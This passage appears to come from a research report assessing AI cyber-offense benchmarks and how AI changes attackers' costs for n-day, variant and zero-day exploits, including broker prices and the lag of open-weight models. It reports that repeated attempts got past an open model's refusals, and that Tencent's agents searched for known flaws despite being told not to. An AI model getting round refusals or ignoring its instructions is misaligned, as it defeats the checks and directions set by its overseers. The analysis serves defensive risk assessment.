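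Errors in the benchmark also keep the practical maximum score below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks. TrendAI's score of 97% is above the 95% that Epoch AI treats as the maximum. Either the 95% estimate is too low, or many rounds of development fitted the system to what the grader accepts.

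GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.7-point lead over Mythos 5 could also be due to chance. It amounts to about 11 of 1,507 tasks, and two equally capable models could easily differ by two or three points. Tech Jack Solutions adds that published scores aren't directly comparable, partly because some come from the 300-task sample.

### What a high score can still rule out

Suppose that a description never makes the target flaw harder to trigger. Then, for the same model, flaws and budget:

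P(trigger the target, no hint) ≤ P(trigger the target, description)

The level 1 score is therefore an upper limit on how many of those flaws the model would trigger without help. This limit was useful in 2025, because a model that reproduced 20% of the flaws when told about them couldn't be expected to find more than 20% of them unaided. With a level 1 score of 83%, the unguided rate could be 5% or 80%. The limit never applied to the total number of flaws a model finds, which can include others. Without a spending limit, Opus 4.6 triggered some flaw in 66.3% of CyberGym-E2E's tasks, about the same as its original level 1 score.

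A low score can therefore still be reassuring about unguided search of this kind of software, provided that the model had enough time and didn't refuse the task. A high score offers no such reassurance, but it does show that a model can turn a report of a memory flaw into a crashing input. That matters for n-day risk because defenders can no longer rely on attackers lacking this skill.

Scores near a test's ceiling don't show which of the strongest models is more capable. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason some people judged GPT-5.5 to be about as capable as Mythos Preview, since many of the tests used to compare them were nearly saturated. The two models' scores differed clearly on harder tests such as ExploitBench.

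A high score on a reproduction test also doesn't predict what a model will find in a particular program. CyberGym includes seven old flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to Epoch AI, when Mythos Preview searched the current version of curl, it found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that weren't real. Curl's developers had already used several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find. A reproduction test always contains a known flaw, so its score can't reflect how few flaws a program may have left.

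Evaluators can get more out of level 1 by using only some of its tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* uses ten that CyberGym's creators recommend as a mix of tasks that strong agents usually solve and tasks they rarely solve. This subset takes few resources to run and leaves room for scores to improve, but each task is worth ten percentage points. The tasks that strong agents rarely solve are also more likely than most to have faulty descriptions, so evaluators should check any hard subset by hand.

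### Flaws that a model may remember

Models may have read about old flaws during training, and this would distort each hint level differently. At level 0, a model that remembers a flaw in a certain function doesn't have to search for it, so the unguided test becomes a hinted one. Target-only grading makes this worse, because only the published flaw counts, and that is the one the model may remember. At level 1, the description already gives the approximate location, so the same memory helps much less. At level 3, the model also has the patch, so memory would help much only if it included something about the triggering input.

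A model may have memorized the variant in a seeded search or a published method in an exploitation test. Memorization could therefore raise unguided scores more than hinted ones, making the gap between them smaller than it would be on new flaws. A hinted test would then look like a better proxy for unguided performance than it is.

Wang and colleagues compared level 1 results for flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended:

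| Model | Flaws disclosed before | Flaws disclosed after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the four models showed a statistically significant difference between older and newer flaws, and three did slightly better on the newer ones. GPT-4.1 did worse, but it had only eight successes on newer flaws, so the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to about eight percentage points. At level 0, where memory should help most, GPT-4.1's success rate was no lower on the newer flaws, which is mild evidence against memorisation.

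The corresponding check in CyberGym-E2E also gave mixed results. Without a spending limit, Opus 4.5 found and repaired a flaw in 34.2% of the older tasks and 34.8% of the newer ones. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, but that difference could be due to chance. Newer flaws may also be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to memory, so even a clear drop would be difficult to interpret.

This check no longer works on the original CyberGym. Its newest flaw dates from 21 April 2025, so Opus 4.5, whose training data ended in May 2025, could have seen every task, as could any model with later training data. Shi and colleagues had to add newer flaws to make their comparison. The comparisons that found little sign of memorisation at level 1 all used models that solved less than a fifth of the tasks, so their findings may not hold for models that solve more than four-fifths.

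A model with internet access can also look up a flaw. Tencent told its agents not to search for known vulnerabilities but left them online, and it had to discard and repeat 127 runs in which they searched anyway. It also had to lower its first score, 85.1%, because part of that run had used feedback from the repaired version of the program.

Searching current software for new flaws avoids most of these problems, but only for a while. A secret flaw may become public a week later, which turns a test of discovery into a test on a known flaw (Help Net Security, *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, 2026). Irregular therefore records the exact software versions and the date for each FrontierCyber evaluation.

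## Which capability changes attackers' costs most

A model that finds or exploits more flaws matters to attackers only if it changes what they can afford to do. The common claim that AI "shifts the economics" of cyberattacks can mean that each exploit costs less, that attackers have more usable exploits, or that people who previously couldn't attack now can. Victims are worse off if a gang can now attack through ten products instead of one, or if ten new gangs start up. If a gang only pays $2,000 for an exploit it would have bought anyway for $50,000, it makes more money but its victims are no worse off.

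In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI is a sharp fall in the cost of work that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills, including finding flaws and writing exploits.

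### When a cheaper exploit changes nothing

A simple account of an attack has five terms:

profit = systems reachable × value per system × success rate − exploit cost − cost of running the attack

Reachable systems are those that still have the flaw and that the attacker can contact. The cost of running the attack includes finding targets, delivering the exploit, avoiding detection and collecting the money. A system's value to a spy agency is what the agency would pay for the information on it.

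Suppose that AI cuts the cost of an exploit from $100,000 to $2,000. Each successful break-in is worth $1,000, one attempt in ten succeeds, and running the attack costs $50,000. The result depends on how many systems use the product:

| Product | Systems reachable | Profit with a $100,000 exploit | Profit with a $2,000 exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | $350,000 | $448,000 |
| B | 1,000 | −$50,000 | $48,000 |
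| C | 300 | −$120,000 | −$22,000 |

Only the attack on B is new. Attackers would have gone after A anyway, and attacking C loses money even if the exploit is free. In general, a cheaper exploit creates a new attack only when the attack's profit before paying for the exploit is between the exploit's new cost and its old one.

Some attackers are also limited by resources that money doesn't quickly buy. A ransomware group whose staff can negotiate with only 20 victims at a time gains little from an exploit that reaches 500. Rapid7 says that many of the break-ins it investigates start from known, unfixed weaknesses, and that those attackers needed opportunity more than sophistication. Exploit cost was probably not their main obstacle.

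For this reason, Rodriguez and colleagues propose checking each stage of an attack. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past break-ins, and chose seven typical kinds of attack. They then looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise. An evaluator would test how much AI reduces those requirements and combine the results into a "cost differential score". They compare the method to measuring inflation with a basket of goods, which statisticians update as people's purchases change.

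Zero-day attacks are only one of the seven kinds. Phishing, another kind, relies on deceiving people and may need no software flaw. Rodriguez and colleagues also warn that evaluators concentrate on exploitation and neglect reconnaissance, evasion and staying hidden after a break-in. Their test used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges and is far behind current models, but the warning still applies. In the example above, a free exploit can't make C profitable, but a model that cut the cost of running the attack from $50,000 to $20,000 would produce a profit of $8,000.

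### Attackers who avoid new work

An attacker deciding whether to build an exploit also has to consider the ones already in use. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, studied this choice for mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary computers instead of selected targets. In their model, building an exploit has a large one-time cost, while keeping it in use costs very little. Its income shrinks as people install patches. The attacker does best by using the old exploit until it no longer earns enough, and then replacing it after a time *T\**:

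T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × ΔN]

Here *C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* is the revenue per system, and *ΔN* is the number of systems that the new exploit can reach but the old ones could not. *λ* is the rate at which users patch, and *δ* is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The attacker switches sooner if the new exploit is cheaper or reaches more new systems. As *C* approaches zero, the reason to wait disappears. Allodi and colleagues point out that most security advice assumes this limiting case, an all-powerful attacker who will eventually exploit every available flaw.

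A second exploit for the same version of a program normally reaches no new systems, so the model predicts that mass attackers will build only one. Allodi and colleagues tested this on Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers. The prediction mostly held, and attackers were slow to switch exploits. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

Internet Explorer 7 seemed to be an exception, because attackers used exploits for two flaws in the same version. The flaws were so similar that the code for one exploit was essentially a rearrangement of the other's. Attackers added the second exploit as soon as it took almost no work to build, but it gave them few victims they couldn't already reach. This is the closest the data come to showing what might happen if AI could write exploits with little effort.

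The data were collected in 2013 and don't cover state services that choose their targets. The model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of skilled developers could produce the same pattern, although they doubt it because many sellers compete in underground markets. If attackers are just avoiding unnecessary work, exploits that AI makes easier to develop will mostly replace old ones, but the number of attacks could rise much more if attackers have been waiting for scarce experts.

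More recent figures are still consistent with slow adoption. Garrity counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026, and 148 of them (30%) had been public for more than a year. Attackers may have started exploiting some of these flaws earlier without anyone noticing.

### What exploits sell for

The price of an exploit roughly limits how much AI can save an attacker who could otherwise buy it. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collected price lists that were public in early 2026. The most detailed came from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that buys zero-day exploits and sells them to institutional clients.

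| What the exploit does | Crowdfense's published offer |
|---|---|
| Takes over an iPhone with no action by its owner | $5 million to $7 million |
| Takes over a desktop computer through Chrome | $1.5 million |
| Runs code on a server through WordPress, software for building websites | $500,000 |
| Takes over a desktop computer through Firefox | $300,000 |
| Runs code on a Microsoft Exchange email server | $250,000 |
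| Raises an ordinary user's privileges on Windows or Linux | $100,000 |
| Runs code on a Cisco or Fortinet network device | Up to $100,000 |

These are offers to researchers, not records of sales, and Crowdfense's clients presumably pay more. Still, the differences are large. A model that could produce a secret iPhone exploit would save its user millions of dollars, while one that reproduces an exploit already published online saves almost nothing.

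Much of the price is for secrecy. TrendAI, which has a stake in the comparison because it buys flaws and reports them to the software's developers, found that Crowdfense offered 20 to 40 times as much for a full attack on a phone as researchers could win for one at TrendAI's hacking contests. For home routers, Crowdfense offered only two to five times as much. Anthropic spent $2,000 per Windows exploit, a fiftieth of Crowdfense's price, but the two figures are for different products. Anthropic's exploits worked only on unpatched machines, while Crowdfense wants ones that work on patched machines too.

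Prices in criminal markets are harder to interpret. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) lists a WordPress exploit at $105,000 and an Exchange exploit at $200,000, but nobody has verified that either works. Crowdfense's price list suggests that it might pay nearly five times as much for the WordPress exploit if it were as good as the seller claims. The seller may be lying, or may be unable to sell to a broker that checks what it buys.

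Offers for the best exploits were rising before the strongest models appeared. Crowdfense offered up to $3 million in 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. SecurityWeek also reported that Operation Zero, a Russian buyer, raised its top offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million in 2023, citing high demand. If AI makes these exploits plentiful, offers should eventually fall. The lists that TrendAI collected are too early to show such a fall because they predate Mythos Preview.

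### N-days: cheap exploits for flaws that few people attack

Exploits built from patches are cheap and have many potential victims, because many organizations take weeks to install a patch. Anthropic's Windows exploits cost about as much as a laptop. An attacker also needs much less skill if an AI model reads the patch and writes the code.

However, many of these exploits were already free. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 21,667 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026 and found public or working exploit code for 19% of them, or about 4,100. Flashpoint recorded attacks on only 239 flaws in the same period, about one for every 17 with exploit code.

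Attackers use a small and falling share of flaws. The 495 newly exploited flaws in Garrity's count equal 1.4% of the flaws published in the same six months. The ratio was 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and peaked at 2.7% in late 2023. Published flaws increased by 45% from the previous six months, and newly exploited ones by 10%. The ratio isn't strictly the share of new flaws that attackers use, because many of the 495 were older and attackers may still exploit the recent ones.

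A low ratio could mean that attackers ignore most flaws because exploits are expensive, in which case AI could cause a large increase in attacks. It could also mean that they ignore them because the software is obscure or the flaw gives them little, in which case cheaper exploits won't help them. Flashpoint's figures favour the second explanation, since attackers seem to ignore most flaws even when someone has already written the exploit. But some public exploit code doesn't work, which weakens this evidence.

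AI helps attackers more when no public exploit exists or when one arrives late. VulnCheck (2026) reports that about a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Whoever attacked those flaws must have had a private exploit. A rival gang without access to it could now try to build its own from the patch. A model that reproduces patched flaws would give that gang a usable exploit it didn't have, rather than just lower the cost of an existing one.

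### Variants: a clue that defenders receive first

A variant hunter also starts from a ready-made clue, but the resulting exploit can work against fully updated systems. In the work-averse model, a second exploit for the same software adds nothing while the first one works. Once most users have installed the patch, the first exploit works on almost no systems, and a variant can restore access to nearly all of those lost. The variant may also take little work to exploit, because the attacker can reuse code and techniques from the earlier flaw, as the Internet Explorer attackers did.

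The strongest reason to expect less from variants is that defenders usually learn of the original flaw first. Maintainers often receive a report weeks before the patch is public, and they know the code better than an outsider does. They could have a model search for variants of the flaw before they release the patch. If they did this well every time, an attacker who started from the public patch would usually find nothing.

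They evidently haven't always done so, since variants made up 41% of the exploited zero-days that Google detected in 2022. Dirty Frag had a more mixed outcome, because a researcher found the flaw first but it became public before a patch was ready.

How much AI helps attackers here depends largely on whether maintainers search for variants whenever they write a fix. A large company can add this search to its release process, but a volunteer who maintains a small library may not have the money for the model or the time to check its reports. Attackers would then do best by watching the patches of widely used projects with few maintainers. Nobody has published what it costs to find a variant with a current model, so the size of this effect is less certain than for n-days or zero-days.

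### Zero-days: the largest saving, for buyers who already had them

Zero-days were the most expensive exploits, so AI can cut their cost by the most. OpenAI didn't publish the cost of the supervised search in which GPT-6 Astra broke out of a browser. If it was $150,000, that would be a tenth of what Crowdfense offers for a desktop Chrome attack. Installing patches promptly doesn't protect against a zero-day until the developers learn of the flaw.

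But the main buyers of zero-days are governments and the companies that supply them, and they already had what they needed for many targets. An agency that makes an iPhone exploit for $500,000 instead of buying it for $7 million saves $6.5 million. That saving makes no difference to the people it was already attacking, but the agency may well spend it on attacking more people.

The change would be larger for attackers outside this market, such as criminals and smaller states that brokers won't serve. Ransomware groups already benefit from zero-days to some extent. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware first came to light through zero-day attacks. Ransomware groups didn't necessarily launch all of those attacks, because they may have picked up some of the flaws after others had used them.

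Shared discovery also makes a zero-day less valuable by shortening its useful life. If AI cuts the cost of a zero-day by 90% and its useful life by 80%, the cost per usable day falls by only half. If the useful life falls by 95% instead, the cost per usable day doubles.

Rediscovery protects people better against long espionage campaigns than against one brief extortion campaign. A spy agency that wants to reach new targets for years cares a great deal whether its exploit will keep working, while a ransomware group that breaks into hundreds of companies over a weekend hardly cares whether its exploit will still work in a year.

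### A ledger for two attackers

The ledger below compares a ransomware group with a state service that wants access to ten particular organizations. The patching speeds and the price of the state's exploit come from published data. The other figures are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to check.

| Assumption | Ransomware group | State service |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations that use the product | 1,000 | 10 |
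| Value of a successful break-in | $50,000 on average | $1 million |
| Success rate against a vulnerable organization | 10% | 50% |
| Cost of running the attack | $1,000 per vulnerable organization | $1 million in total |
| Half-life of unpatched systems | 18 days | 3 days |
| Exploit available without AI | A free public one, 30 days after the patch | A zero-day bought for $1.5 million |
| AI exploit from a patch | $20,000, ready on day 1 | $20,000, ready on day 1 |
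| AI search for a variant | $100,000, with a 15% chance of a working exploit | $100,000, with a 30% chance |
| AI search for an unrelated zero-day | $200,000, with a 25% chance | $300,000, with a 50% chance |

Both attackers need 12 days to prepare after they have an exploit for a patched flaw. If an AI search fails, they fall back on the exploit they would have used without AI. The gain from each ability is therefore:

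gain = chance of success × (profit with the AI exploit − profit without AI) − cost of the search

For the exploit built from a patch, the chance of success is 1 and the search cost is $20,000.

Each vulnerable organization is worth $4,000 to the ransomware group after running costs. With the public exploit, the attack starts on day 42, when about 200 organizations are still vulnerable, and earns about $0.8 million. With an AI-written exploit, it starts on day 13, when about 600 are vulnerable, and earns about $2.4 million. A variant or another zero-day reaches all 1,000 organizations and earns $4 million, but the search for one usually fails.

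| Ransomware group: gain from each AI ability | N-day exploit | Variant | Zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions as listed | $1.6 million | $0.4 million | $0.6 million |
| Organizations patch with a half-life of 3 days | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $0.8 million |
| A public exploit appears on day 1 | None | $0.1 million | $0.2 million |
| The group can buy a reliable zero-day for $200,000 | None | None | None |
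| The group can handle only 20 victims | None | None | None |

The state service makes a profit of $2.5 million from the zero-day it buys. An exploit that AI develops from a patch is useless to the service at first, because only about one in twenty of its targets is still vulnerable when the attack begins.

| State service: gain from each AI ability | N-day exploit | Variant | Zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
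| Assumptions as listed | None | $0.35 million | $0.45 million |
| Targets patch with a half-life of 55 days | $0.7 million | $0.35 million | $0.45 million |
| The service already holds a suitable zero-day | None | None | None |
| The service has no supplier of zero-days | None | $1.1 million | $1.7 million |

Patching speed can reverse the ranking for both attackers. The ransomware group gains most from n-day exploits, unless the half-life is below about six days, when it gains more from zero-days. The state service gains most from zero-days unless its targets' half-life is longer than about 39 days. In that case, it does better to wait for a patch to a product the targets use and attack before they install it. TrendAI describes a state-sponsored group doing something similar in 2025, when it began exploiting a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access software about a month after the patch.

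An attacker with a dependable supplier saves little or nothing by searching with AI at these prices. The state service without a supplier gains almost four times as much from discovering zero-days with AI as the one that can buy them. This suggests that the worst effect of AI-found zero-days would come from new attackers rather than from savings by established ones.

The ledger leaves out some advantages of each route. A state service can use a zero-day whenever it likes, but it has to wait for a patch to the right product before it can use an n-day. A ransomware group can build n-day exploits for many products a year, but it may find a zero-day only occasionally. If the group built an exploit from every new patch, its n-day gain would multiply until it ran out of staff to handle the victims.

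At the patching speeds in published data, building exploits from patches probably changes costs most for criminals who attack large numbers of organizations. Finding zero-days changes costs most for attackers who want well-defended targets and can't already buy a way in. Finding variants of known vulnerabilities falls in between, mainly because nobody knows how often a search for one succeeds. All of these gains require a model that can write a working exploit, not just cause a crash.

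### Defenders' discoveries as material for attackers

Every flaw that defenders find and fix with AI turns a potential zero-day into a patch that attackers can read, so n-days and zero-days are not the separate supplies this account has treated them as so far. In May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI-assisted discovery would lead to a "patch wave" (reported in Paganini, 2026, *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*).

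Fixing a flaw still reduces the expected number of exposed systems if:

P(attack if nobody fixes it) > P(attack after the patch) × share of systems still unpatched

With today's figures, this condition is easy to meet. If attackers use 1.4% of patched flaws and 35% of systems are unpatched when attacks begin, the right-hand side is about 0.5%, so defenders should publish the fix if attackers have more than a 0.5% chance of finding and using the flaw without it. If cheap exploits raised the first figure to 10% and attacks began when 60% of systems were unpatched, the threshold would rise to 6%. Better models would also make attackers more likely to find the flaw unaided, so the case for fixing it would probably remain strong.

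The inequality adds up everyone's exposure, so it doesn't show who bears it. Almost any fix makes an organization safer if it updates within days, but one that never updates only loses the protection of the flaw's obscurity. A patch wave would therefore widen the difference between them, and it could slow down even careful organizations by giving them more patches to test.

Attackers have made little use of these discoveries so far. Garrity combined two lists of flaws that researchers had found with AI and matched them against VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. He concludes that the danger of AI-assisted discovery has been overstated relative to the evidence.

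That conclusion may be premature, because most of the flaws aren't public yet. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published CVE entries, and attackers had used one of those. If every finding became a public flaw and attackers used 1.3% of them, that would add about 300 exploited flaws, compared with 495 from all sources in the first half of 2026. Many of the findings may turn out to be minor, so 300 is only a rough indication of scale. The effect would also be much smaller if the patches arrived over several years instead of a few months.

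### Access to the model as part of the price

The ledger assumes that both attackers can use a capable model at its normal price, but companies try to prevent this. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* describes software vendors using models such as Mythos Preview to fix their products before the public had access to those models. Public models have filters that block work on exploits. An attacker has to get past the filters, steal or rent someone else's access, or use a weaker model, and each adds to the exploit cost.

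Filters can make the cost very high for an ordinary user. GPT-5.5 made no progress in ExploitGym with filters on, so its low price per token was irrelevant. But restrictions raise costs more for some attackers than for others. A state service may be able to steal a model, break into an approved user's account or train its own model, while a small criminal group probably can't. Access controls are most likely to stop the new attackers in the ledger.

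These controls largely don't apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put their lag behind the strongest closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI based the shorter figure on 70 cyber tasks, each testing a narrow skill. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such tests, and the simulated networks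 had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Safeguards hardly affected the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusals. The models were also cheap:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One network attack, using 100 million tokens | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | About $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
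| Average task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| Average task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

These are the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so an attacker's actual costs could differ. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times. Those extra runs are useful for a task the model sometimes completes, such as crashing a program from a description, but not for one it never completes.

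The lag also affects which abilities attackers get first. If GLM-5.2 is close to Opus 4.6, its users can find and trigger flaws quite well, as Opus 4.6 did in Firefox, but can seldom exploit them. AISI didn't run the Firefox search or ExploitGym on GLM-5.2, so the comparison is approximate.

Mythos Preview was the first model to write exploits for a substantial share of the flaws in these tests. If the 4 to 7 month lag applied to it, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Once an open model does, its users will be able to try to develop exploits from every patch released in the meantime, and any organization that skipped those updates will be exposed to all the resulting exploits at once.
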